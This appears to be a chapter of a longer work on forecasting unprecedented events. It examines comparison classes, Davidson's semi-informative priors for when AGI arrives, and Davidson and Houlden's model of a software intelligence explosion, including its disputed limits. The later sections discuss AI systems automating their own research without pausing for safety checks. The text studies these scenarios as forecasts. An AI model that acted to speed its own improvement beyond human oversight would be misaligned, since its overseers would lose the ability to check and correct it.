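The members should also resemble the new case in the causes that matter. A commenter on taw's post explains that comparison classes work because things that look alike usually share the hidden features that determine what happens to them. Taw had also dismissed cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, because every earlier promise of eternal life had failed. Another commenter compared it instead with recoveries from what doctors once considered irreversible death, such as heart transplants and resuscitation. He then criticised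 his own class because all his examples concerned the heart, which is basically a pump, while cryonics has to preserve the brain. Somebody else brought up people who had survived a long time without air after drowning in icy water. By then the argument had moved from comparison classes to the mechanisms by which brains survive.

Judging similarity seems to already require a causal model. In 1900 nobody had built a powered aeroplane or a perpetual motion machine, and inventors had failed at both many times. Counting the failures gives no reason to think one more likely than the other. Commenters on taw's post pointed out that people could still tell the two apart, because birds fly and there are independent physical reasons to think perpetual motion impossible.

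The model used to judge similarity can also be wrong. Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, describes the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, in which the bomb's designers assumed that only one of its two forms of lithium would contribute to the explosion. The other did too, and the yield was 2.5 times what they expected. They had treated the most important difference between this bomb and a simpler one as irrelevant.

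Supporters of comparison classes can answer that a forecaster often needs much less than a full causal model. Flyvbjerg's data show that nuclear plants overrun their budgets more than solar farms do, and a planner can use this without knowing why. When a forecaster has thousands of projects, she can learn from the data which features matter. She can't do that with four growth jumps or one kind of superhuman machine, so she has to decide which features matter from her understanding of the causes. The fewer members a class has, the more she has to rely on a causal model, and the classes available for unprecedented events are usually small or doubtful.

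The forecaster should also choose the class before she knows what it implies. In the email discussion *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson warns that leaving out data because of how they would change the result can bias an analysis. Kahneman chose his class without knowing what it implied when he asked Fox about other curriculum teams, since he did not know what Fox would say. A participant in the same discussion thought the outside view had worked in that case because the class was obvious, and worried that a list of tests would only encourage people to argue that their favourite class was obvious too.

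Nearly everyone who proposes a comparison class for capable machines already knows what forecast it implies. A partial remedy would be to have people with no stake in the debate list the features that matter, and have others find cases that share those features before anyone calculates a base rate. This would make it harder to choose a class for the forecast it implies, but the list would still depend on untrained judgement of what matters.

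### Combining several poor classes

De Neufville accepts that a comparison becomes less useful as the similarity weakens, but thinks a weak one is still better than none. Hanson likewise argues that intuition from the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. On this view, a forecaster can use several classes and see what range of estimates they give, without having to find the single correct one, much as Davidson does with classes of research goals when he estimates when human-level AI will arrive.

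For natural extinction this works well, because mammals, mass extinctions and humanity's own record all indicate low rates. It also worked in one direction for the fusion plant, since every comparison raised the estimated cost. Capable machines are harder because the classes give such different estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster puts the chance of human extinction at 0.1% when she uses technologies as the comparison class, 2% when she uses vertebrates and 90% when she uses the other human species. If she gives each class at least 5% of the weight, her combined figure must lie between 4.7% and 81%. That range rules out a negligible risk and certain extinction, but little else. Almost all of the 4.7% comes from the 5% weight she gave to the other human species, so a critic who gives that class no weight would get a figure between 0.1% and 2%.

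Some broad quantities are easier to bound than particular events. One commenter on taw's post noted that people had repeatedly expected shortages of coal or food to stop economic growth, when earlier 20-year periods since 1800 would have correctly suggested continued growth of 2% to 3% a year. Yudkowsky suspected cherry-picking and asked how the same method would have done with nuclear weapons, the Moon landing or the internet. The commenter answered that none of those had changed the long-run trend. This is a reasonable defence for forecasts of growth over a couple of decades, but a class that starts in 1800 leaves out most of the time when growth was far slower, so it is poorly suited to predicting another jump in the growth rate.

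A comparison class that tells us little about an event can still tell us about its forecasters. *The outside view isn't magic* distinguishes two faults that comparison classes expose, incomplete models and human bias, and describes bias as harder to cure with more data. Past predictions of a new world reveal little about what machines can do, but they show how readily people come to expect such a world. Taw's class is therefore a reason to discount the believers' confidence, and a much weaker reason to put the chance of the event near zero.

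Agreement between several comparison classes is most convincing when their errors have different sources. Past inventions, resource scares and political crises share a source of error, because we know about all of them from people who survived. None of these classes would contain an extinction, whether the danger had been large or small, so their agreement that the world usually carries on is not independent evidence about extinction risk. The shared error hardly matters for a forecast of next decade's growth.

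## An ignorance prior applied to the arrival of human-level AI

Even forecasters who disagree about the right comparison class for human-level AI agree that decades of research did not produce it. Laplace's rule can turn such a run of failures into a probability. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used the rule to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy and focused on the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 because the foundation's chief executive had said in 2016 that he saw a better than 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

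Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and each year since has learned only how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what this person should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive.

### Trials and the first-trial probability

Davidson first treats each calendar year as one **trial** that might have produced AGI. He starts counting in 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth launched AI as a research field, and assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. The **first-trial probability**, p, is the chance of success an observer would have given the first trial in advance. Laplace's uniform prior sets p at 1/2. Davidson lets the forecaster choose p but keeps the rest of Laplace's rule.

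After n failures, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(n + 1/p). If we multiply together the chances that each of the next m trials fails, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success is

m / (n + m + 1/p − 1).

By 2020 there had been 64 failures, and there would be 16 more trials by 2036. Laplace's p of 1/2 gives a 16/(64 + 16 + 1), or 20%, chance of success by 2036. A p of 1/300 gives 16/(64 + 16 + 299), or 4%. The middle column of the table shows 1/p − 1, the number of years the forecaster would have allowed in 1956 for an even chance of success.

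| First-trial probability | Years to an even chance, as seen in 1956 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 2,999 | 0.5% |

Davidson rejects the first row because it implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast, and anyone could have known this in 1956. Updating on sixty-four years without AGI does not fully correct the mistake, so he thinks 20% is still too high.

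In his version, the forecast also no longer depends on the length of a trial. Suppose a forecaster decides that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years. With yearly trials she needs p = 1/181, and with monthly trials p = 1/2161. Both give a 6.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

Under this formula, the forecast for 2036 can't exceed 16/80, or 20%, however high p is, so 64 years of failure rule out great confidence that AGI is imminent. They give much less support to great doubt that it will arrive soon. Someone who starts at p = 1/300 lowers the chance for the next year only to 1/364, because 64 years of failure wouldn't surprise a person who expected to wait about three centuries. Davidson concludes that anyone whose forecast for 2036 is well below 5% must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, unless they are using evidence his model leaves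 out.

The drawback is that this prior responds slowly to evidence. With p = 1/300, Davidson's prior is equivalent to 300 imaginary trials, one of them a success, while Laplace's is equivalent to only two trials. Davidson can make his prior respond faster by assuming half an imaginary success instead of one, and he considers anything in that range reasonable, but at p = 1/300 the change only lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 3.6%. Much of the appeal of an ignorance prior was that evidence would quickly correct a bad choice, but after 64 years Davidson's answer still depends mostly on p.

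### Choosing p from comparison classes

Davidson calls the result a **semi-informative prior** because he chooses p using a few general facts about technology, without a detailed account of how AGI might work. He gets those facts from four comparison classes.

| Comparison class | What it suggests for p | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
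| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class he lists 11 achievements, which took a median of 75 years. All 11 succeeded, so the list provides little evidence about how often such efforts fail. He allows for this with a conservative estimate of a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to p = 1/300. His optimistic estimate is a 50% chance within 50 years, which corresponds to p of about 1/50.

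The second class limits p because AGI would presumably transform work, and such transformations are rare. Davidson assumes there have been two in history and gives more weight to years with faster technological progress. The third class is a check on the method. If ten fields are each trying to build something transformative, a high p for each would imply that several such technologies are about to arrive, which he doesn't expect.

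The conjectures have the best data of the four classes, since AI Impacts measured how long they took to resolve. But Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He combined the classes informally and chose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He calls all the arguments "fairly weak" and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

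His reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and cheaply turning lead into gold. A forecaster who relied on those would choose a much lower p. Choosing p therefore raises the same disagreement over what to count that made comparison classes so hard to use for capable machines. The disagreement matters less here, because increasing p from 1/3000 to 1/50 raises the forecast only from 0.5% to 12%.

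The starting date matters less. If p is 1/300, starting the count in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may use, raises the forecast from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate work since then, lowers it to 0.2% if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson instead weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 contains only 139 to 220 trials, and the forecast is about 3%.

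### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is also a crude measure of effort when the field is growing quickly. Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He uses percentages because he doesn't know even roughly how much work AGI requires. If every researcher-year were one trial, nearly all the probability would fall within one or two orders of magnitude of effort, and a field growing exponentially would cover that range in about 20 years. He thinks that forecast is far too precise given his uncertainty.

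To choose p for the new trials, he assumes that they would give the same forecast as calendar years for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average rate for American research. AI was growing faster, with the number of peer-reviewed papers rising by about 11% a year, so each calendar year counts as roughly 2.5 ordinary ones. That makes about 159 failed trials so far and 40 more trials by 2036, and the formula gives 40/(159 + 40 + 299), or 8%. If he takes 8.6% as the normal rate of growth, the forecast falls to 5.1%.

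Davidson's third definition counts 1% increases in the largest amount of computing used to develop any one AI system. His starting amount is the computing a dollar would have bought in 1956. By 2020 the price of computing had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and training the language model GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million, so the largest amount had grown by about 17.7 orders of magnitude. He expected prices to fall another hundredfold by 2036. The largest amount would then grow by a further 3.3 orders of magnitude if the most expensive project costs $100 million, or by 6.3 if it costs $100 billion.

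He also needs a rate for converting research into computing. An OpenAI analysis had found that better algorithms reduced the computing needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 doublings, while the total stock of research roughly doubled. He therefore treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing. At that rate, the 299 ordinary years in the formula become about 27 orders of magnitude of computing. The cheaper scenario gives 3.3/(17.7 + 3.3 + 27.3), or 7%, and the expensive one gives 13%.

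Davidson adds three estimates based on biology. One assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a project uses as much computing as a human brain does in its first 30 years. The other two use the computing done by all nervous systems during evolution, and one of them spreads the probability log-uniformly. These two count failures only from the point when projects could afford to run something like a brain for two weeks, which excludes most past failures and raises the forecast. Averaging all four estimates gives 15%, but he admits that the biological ones depart somewhat from the spirit of the exercise because they make claims about what AGI requires.

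### Weighting the models

The three definitions give central forecasts of 4%, 8% and 15%, and Davidson sees no decisive reason to prefer one. He gives each a starting weight of 30%, assigns the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible, and then updates these weights on the fact that AGI had not been built by 2020.

As a simpler example, suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to yearly first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. The chance of 64 failures in a row is 12% under the first, 61% under the second and 94% under the third. Bayes' rule therefore changes the weights from a third each to 7%, 36% and 56%. The forecast for 2036 falls from 9.5% to 5.4% because the model with the highest first-trial probability loses most of its weight.

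If the forecaster allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible, a higher p can lead to a lower forecast. With a 20% initial probability of impossibility, the forecast is 7.9% when p is 1/50 but only 5.9% when p is 1/10. If AGI was likely to be easy, decades of failure are good evidence that it can't be done at all, and with p at 1/10 they raise the probability of impossibility from 20% to 67%. Davidson takes this as a strong reason to keep p below 1/20, since most experts think AGI is feasible in principle and 64 years of failure should not overturn that view.

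| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly first-trial probability | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late starting date | None | 15% | 80% |
| Starting weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on computing | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on impossibility | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
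| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson set the weights by intuition. He considers the outer columns quite extreme, because each combines several cautious or several bold assumptions. The range from 1% to 18% therefore shows how his estimate changes as he varies his inputs, and nobody has shown how often such ranges contain the right answer.

One academic who reviewed the report would have kept the priors separate and attached a degree of confidence to each, because merging them hides how unsure the forecaster is, which is also the argument for using ranges of probability. Davidson replied that he wanted to start with the simplest version. His single figure of 8% is easier to use, but someone deciding how urgently to prepare for AGI would want to know that plausible inputs also give 1% and 18%.

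### Objections to the model

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, stresses that the result depends heavily on p and on a subjective choice of comparison classes. The figures are easy to confuse, and the guide itself gives Davidson's best guess for p as 4%, which is actually his forecast for 2036. A p of 4% would have produced a forecast of 15%.

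Davidson agrees that p matters most and that choosing it takes "highly subjective" judgement. It should be what a sensible person would have said in 1956, but he chose it knowing that the next 64 years of attempts had failed. If this knowledge led him to choose a lower p, he has counted the failures twice. He suggests a test that could help, which is to list what people in 1920 expected to be the century's great developments and check whether the method would have been well calibrated. Until somebody does this, the formula still depends on an untrained judgement, though it makes that judgement explicit and limits how much it can change the answer.

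A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* made a more basic objection and called the prior "useless". The commenter thought it made no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial", let alone to give it a probability that governs all later ones. Taken literally, the model is certainly wrong, because it makes AGI most likely to arrive in 1956, when computers could do almost nothing.

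Davidson replies that the trials are a convenience. The formula supplies a distribution over how much time, research or computing AGI will take, which can be judged without believing in the trials. He also tried models in which AGI needs several separate achievements, so that success in the first years is almost impossible. When he held the chance of success in the first 100 years at 25%, requiring two achievements instead of one raised the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, because probability moved from the early years to later ones. Models in which the steps must come in order also gave results within a factor of two of the original after about 50 years. So the commenter is right about the first trial, but the mistake has little effect on a forecast made in 2020.

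That agreement depends on not knowing how many steps are left. Suppose three independent achievements are still missing after 64 years, and each follows Laplace's rule. The chance of completing all three by 2036 is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If only one is missing, the chance is 20%. A forecaster would learn more from finding out how many are missing than from refining p in any way.

This is the most damaging objection, because the person in isolation never sees what AI systems can do. Davidson says this evidence will be the most important that some people have. Leaving it out can also make the forecast too high in the short run. In 2021 a forecaster might have looked at the best systems and ruled out AGI before the end of 2025. Adding that assumption lowers Davidson's central figure from 8% to 4.6%.

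Davidson defends the omission on the grounds that the report is a starting point, and that readers should then ask whether the evidence it excludes would raise or lower the estimate. His employer, Open Philanthropy, seems to have read it that way. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls that around 2020, so far as the foundation had a view, its median was about 30 years away, and that Davidson's report gave significantly later dates. His central forecast gives human-level AI a less than 50% chance of arriving by 2100.

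The work left Davidson less inclined to trust any prior that appeals to simplicity or symmetry. He now recommends basing priors on comparison classes wherever possible, preferably several of them. The formula for ignorance priors was still useful, because it let him calculate how far 64 failures should move a given starting opinion, which he could not have done with the comparison classes alone.

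### From 8% to the forecasts of 2026

A forecaster who adopts Davidson's prior in 2026 should start from 4.6%, since 2025 ended without AGI in his sense. Most of the fall from 8% is because five fewer years remain before 2036.

The AI Impacts survey published in September 2026 forecast an even chance that machines could do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098. Epoch AI puts Davidson's central forecast at about 11% by 2050. Moving from 11% to 50% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 89/11, or about 8, and slightly more if we compare the two forecasts at 2042. Davidson's figure for 2100 is 20%, so matching the survey's forecast for occupations requires a ratio of only 4.

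The first gap is larger than it looks because the definitions differ. "Every task" includes physical work, while Davidson's AGI needs to manage only virtually all cognitive tasks, so the same respondents should expect his AGI at least as early. Causal models can give even earlier dates, such as 2030 for the updated version of Davidson's own later model. These models forecast "transformative AI", which may not arrive at the same time as AGI. If we ignore that difference, someone who accepts such a date must put the chance of AGI by 2036 above 50%.

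The table shows how strong the evidence must be to reach various forecasts for 2036. Each entry is the required likelihood ratio, the new odds divided by the old.

| Starting probability | To reach 25% | To reach 50% | To reach 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |
| 4.6% | 7 | 21 | 62 |
| 8% | 4 | 12 | 35 |
| 18% | 1.5 | 5 | 14 |

Raising the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 50% moves the odds from 8:92 to 1:1, which requires the progress since 2021 to have been about 12 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Someone might reach that ratio by giving progress this fast a 60% chance in the first case and a 5% chance in the second. A sceptic who remembers fields that advanced quickly and then stalled might say 60% and 20%, a ratio of 3, which raises 8% only to 21% and 4.6% to 13%. Neither can look up the second percentage, because it depends on how often rapid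 progress stops short of human-level ability, and nobody has a good record of that.

Four independent findings that each double the odds together multiply them by 16. But better results in mathematics, programming and translation may all come from the same larger models, in which case the later results add much less evidence than the first. Growth in computing can also be counted twice. Davidson's third definition already treats it as additional trials, so a forecaster should enter faster growth there and count as new evidence only what the systems turned out to do with the added computing. The survey answers are not separate evidence either, because the respondents had seen the same progress.

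The choice of prior would matter even if the evidence were strong. If two forecasters agree that progress since 2021 warrants a likelihood ratio of 12, but one started from Davidson's low figure of 1% and the other from his high figure of 18%, they now give AGI by 2036 chances of 11% and 72%.

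## Estimating how far AI could go beyond human ability

Davidson could count 64 years of failed attempts when estimating when human-level AI would arrive. Forecasters have no such record for how far AI could improve after overtaking the best humans. In August 2025, he and Tom Houlden estimated this anyway in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They wanted to know how fast AI would improve once it did its own research, which depends partly on how much room for improvement is left.

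### AI that improves its own software

The underlying argument comes from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Davidson and Daniel Eth wrote earlier in 2025 for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that AI could become much more capable even on existing chips, through better training methods, data and network designs. Better software would amount to more and better AI researchers, whose work would improve the software again. Davidson and Eth are replying to sceptics of runaway AI progress, who often doubt that AI systems could build better chips fast enough.

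Davidson and Houlden start their model on the day a company fully automates AI research. They suppose that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each as capable as that person but thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies the research labour by 900. They then hold computing power fixed and assume that nobody pauses to check the new systems for safety. After each doubling of software quality, the time needed for the next doubling changes by a factor of

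2^(p(1/r − 1)).

Here r is the number of times software doubles when researchers double their total work to date. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1, progress slows. p measures how well researchers work in parallel. At its central value of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 23%.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has recently doubled about every three months. If automation makes progress eight times as fast, the first doubling takes 11 days. With r at its central value of 1.2 and no limit on software, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 11 months. Because that is impossible, Davidson and Houlden reduce r by the same amount after every doubling, so that it reaches zero when software can improve no further. Starting from 1.2, r falls below 1 after one sixth of the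 possible doublings, and progress slows from then on.

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |

### The first two parameters

Evidence for the initial speed-up comes mainly from asking people. Five AI researchers estimated that full automation would speed up overall progress by 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. When the same researchers estimated the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the mean was 14. Their answers depended on the form of the question, as did those of the people AI Impacts surveyed about tasks and occupations. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so they double the two means to 10 and 28 for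 software alone. A simple economic model gave 15, and another set of interviews led to 21. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

Davidson and Houlden base their estimate of r on Epoch's finding that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They double this to 2.8 because efficient training also produces more capable systems, and raise it to 4 to allow for improvements made after training. They then cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger machines that nobody had yet designed methods for. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 to allow for improvements becoming harder to find by 2030. The cut from 3 to 1.7 uses the ratio of two measured rates, but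 most of the other adjustments are judgements.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The ranges fall on both sides of 1, so the data do not show whether progress would speed up or slow down. The measures of research effort and its results are also poor.

The last cut to r also depends on the distance to the limits. Davidson and Houlden assumed that r falls from 1.7 to zero over ten orders of magnitude, or by 0.17 for each, and that researchers would cover three of them by 2030. If they had assumed six orders of magnitude, the same calculation would have given an r of 0.85, and progress would slow from the start. Sixteen would have given about 1.4. The distance is the least certain number in the model, and it affects the estimate of r even though the simulation draws the two separately.

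### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with randomly drawn values and counted how often a given amount of progress happened within a short period. They measure progress in years, where one year is the combined gain from better software and more computing power in a recent year. They estimate that the improvement from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT was about three years of progress.

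| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years | 57% | 41% |
| At least ten years | 18% | 12% |

They advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously, so their headline results are about 60% and 20%. In a variant where automation arrives gradually, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson thinks this is mainly because the variant starts with higher values of r and farther from the limits.

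Lukas Finnveden, commenting on the forum LessWrong, worked out where the two headline figures come from. If r stays at 1, three years of progress fit into one year whenever the initial speed-up is above six. The limits lower the chance of this by only 5 to 10 percentage points, because they are at least six years of progress away. They have a larger effect on the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one. Finnveden found that removing the limits raised that chance to about 60%, roughly the probability that r starts above 1. Keeping the limits but setting r to its maximum also gave about 60%, roughly the probability that the limits are more than ten years of progress away. Both conditions hold about a third of the time, and the gradual slowdown near the limits reduces the chance to about 20%.

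The three-year result therefore depends mostly on quantities for which there is some evidence, though it is thin. The ten-year result depends heavily on how much software can improve.

### How they estimated the distance

Davidson and Houlden divide the distance into two parts, one up to the efficiency of human learning and one beyond it. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, so thirty years of learning, or about 10⁹ seconds, takes about 10²⁴ operations. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ operations, which makes the training four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Because both figures are uncertain, they widen this estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

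The second part is how much more efficient learning could be than it is in humans. Davidson and Houlden list seven possible advantages and give a range for each.

| Possible advantage over human learning | Gain in efficiency | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000 times | Calculation from language models |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 times | Hours people spend studying |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times | Guess |
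| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | Guess |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times | Rough calculation from IQ |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times | Guess |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times | Guess |

The first row has the most reasoning behind it. A rule derived from experiments on language models recommends about 20 pieces of training data for every adjustable number in a model. The brain has around 100 trillion connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in thirty years, if we count one a second. If the rule held for brains, a learner given enough data could match a person with far less computation. A colleague calculated the reduction as 4.5 orders of magnitude. But brains may follow a completely different rule, so the range starts at only a factor of ten.

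Two other rows have simpler calculations. A person can study for at most about eight hours a day, while a machine can use all 24, which gives a factor of three. For human variation, Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling the computation used in learning adds about 30 IQ points. A gain of 100 points would then take 3.3 doublings, or a factor of ten.

The remaining four rows give reasons for a gain but no calculation of its size. For example, signals travel slowly through the brain, and each connection can adjust only to what happens nearby, whereas an AI training method can adjust the whole network at once. That is a good reason to expect some gain, but it does not show whether the gain is threefold or a millionfold. Davidson filled such gaps with his interviewees' guesses. The range for better learning algorithms covers all other possible improvements, and he agrees that it is "especially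 ungrounded". These four rows contribute about half of the total orders of magnitude at both the low and high ends.

Multiplying the low figures gives a gain of about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high figures gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and worried that some gains overlapped, so they reduced the upper end to 10. Adding the gap between the first automated researcher and human learning gives the final range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

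The paper originally gave the total of the high figures as 12. After Finnveden added them up again, Davidson corrected the total but kept the upper end at ten. The correction made the product of the guesses a hundred times larger but did not change the model, so Davidson set the upper end by judgement rather than by multiplying the guesses.

Davidson and Houlden could defend the width of their range by pointing out that the seven gains are unlikely to be all at their lowest or all at their highest. If we treat the gains as independent, with every order of magnitude in each range equally likely, the total falls between roughly 6 and 12 orders of magnitude about 95% of the time, so 4 to 14 is generously wide. But the same calculation gives about a one in four chance that the total exceeds ten, the upper end they adopted. It also assumes that each range is correct, which their critics dispute.

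### The dispute in the comments

A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* wrote that the model seemed "far more detailed than its inputs are known". The commenter asked why, if better data could improve learning 300-fold, it couldn't improve it 3,000-fold or 3-million-fold. Known physical limits barely constrain the answer. The commenter feared that readers would see a long paper with equations and a simulation and greatly overestimate the evidence behind it.

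Davidson replied that the model itself is only four lines long, and that the length comes from trying to estimate its inputs well. Writing out the inputs lets other people change them and see how the results change. He attributed the need for a much wider range of limits to uncertainty in the world, which carries through to the model's results, rather than to a flaw in the model. He also removed "exactly" from the paper's claim to evaluate how dramatic the explosion would be, and added warnings about guesswork.

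The commenter still saw no evidence in the paper about the limits that determine the size of the explosion. Davidson disagreed and listed five things:

- r may already be below 1, in which case rapid progress would soon fade.
- Ten orders of magnitude is a very large gain compared with past gains in machine learning and most other technologies.
- There is evidence on how much less efficient present methods are than human learning.
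- Readers can check the reasoning behind some of the further gains, such as those from more data.
- People with relevant expertise thought of several more gains that might be large, even if their figures are untrustworthy.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the paper contains no evidence, but the evidence bears on different questions. The value of r affects how quickly software would improve, but is little help in estimating where it would have to stop. Past gains are a useful comparison class for judging whether ten orders of magnitude is a lot. The third and fourth items do concern the limits, but they mostly support a minimum. As Davidson conceded, nothing in the list rules out the view that better learning algorithms could be worth a factor of a billion.

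The comparison with past gains was also weaker than it looked. Epoch found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell about a hundredfold in three years, and it didn't find much larger gains over any period. Finnveden pointed out that this measures how little computation researchers need to reproduce an old ability. The paper's limits concern how much ability they can get from a fixed amount of computation, which may have more room to improve. He added that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005.

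Davidson accepted the first point but answered that transistors began far behind what evolution had achieved. He estimated that the brain's energy efficiency is only about six orders of magnitude short of the physical limit for ordinary, irreversible computing. That estimate bounds how many operations a machine can perform with a given amount of energy, but not how much it can learn from each operation, which is the quantity in dispute.

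Another commenter argued that an output can only be as accurate as the worst input, so a vague guess would be more honest than a simulation. This is too strong, because some inputs matter more than others. Finnveden's analysis shows that the three-year result holds even if the limits are far off. The commenter is closer to right about the ten-year result, but without the model nobody would have known that the two results differ in this way.

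### What a wider range would change

The paper's summary describes its distributions as log-uniform, which is consistent with the simulation drawing the number of orders of magnitude uniformly between 6 and 16. The number of orders of magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of the efficiency gain, so a uniform distribution over that number is a log-uniform distribution over the gain. A forecaster could instead treat the number of orders of magnitude as the quantity of unknown scale, and use a log-uniform distribution for that.

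Davidson and Houlden did not calculate the last three rows of the table, which show the results under the alternative prior and under a range of 1 to 100.

| Prior for the number of orders of magnitude | Median | Chance of more than 10 | Chance of more than 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 6 to 16 (used in the paper) | 11 | 60% | 0% |
| Log-uniform, 6 to 16 | 9.8 | 48% | 0% |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 100 | 10 | 50% | 40% |
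| Uniform, 1 to 100 | 50.5 | 91% | 85% |

For the log-uniform prior from 6 to 16, the chance of more than ten is ln(16/10)/ln(16/6), or 48%. Widening the range to 1 to 100 hardly changes this, because ten is near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale. But the chance of more than 16 rises from zero to 40%, so the wider range would change how someone should prepare for the most extreme outcomes even though the median barely moves.

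The choice between the two priors matters as much as the range. Over a range of 1 to 100 orders of magnitude, the log-uniform prior gives a 50% chance of more than ten and the uniform prior gives 91%. As with the cube factory, both priors express ignorance about the same thing, but here neither is the natural choice. If efficiency has an unknown scale, the invariance argument supports the uniform prior. But if we have no idea whether the number of orders of magnitude is nearer to 2 or 80, it seems odd to be 91% confident that it exceeds ten.

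Finnveden's reasoning gives a rough idea of how the choice of prior affects the ten-year forecast. Multiplying the 60% chance of a high enough r by the chance of more than ten orders of magnitude gives 36% with the paper's own prior, before any deduction for slowing near the limits. The two priors from 1 to 100 give 30% and 55%. Davidson tried a milder change, raising the upper end of the gain over human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. This raised the chance of ten years' progress in a year from about 15% to about 25%, while the three-year result barely changed.

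An upper end of 100 is no better founded than 16. We can set a firm limit, though, if we ask only how few operations a machine could need to learn what the first automated researcher knows. In the model, training that system takes 10²⁸ operations, and no method can use less than one, so the reduction cannot exceed 28 orders of magnitude. A log-uniform prior from 1 to 28 gives a 31% chance of a reduction of more than ten orders of magnitude. This limit does not apply to how much more a machine could learn from the same 10²⁸ operations, which is what Davidson and Houlden chose to estimate.

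### From efficiency to ability

A forecaster who knew how far efficiency could rise would still have to estimate how that would affect the number, speed and capability of AI systems. Davidson and Houlden use an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain in efficiency might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers at 30 times human speed would then have 30 million at 120 times human speed. On the same estimate, the gap between each of them and the best human expert would be nearly three times the gap between that expert and the median expert.

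The forecast uses the human range as its unit of measurement but extends well beyond the best human. AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, similarly defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over the best human expert is twice that expert's lead over the median expert at an AI company. To forecast when such a system will arrive, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to build it without AI help, and then how much AI would shorten the work. Their median forecast was eight months after the arrival of an AI that codes better than any human.

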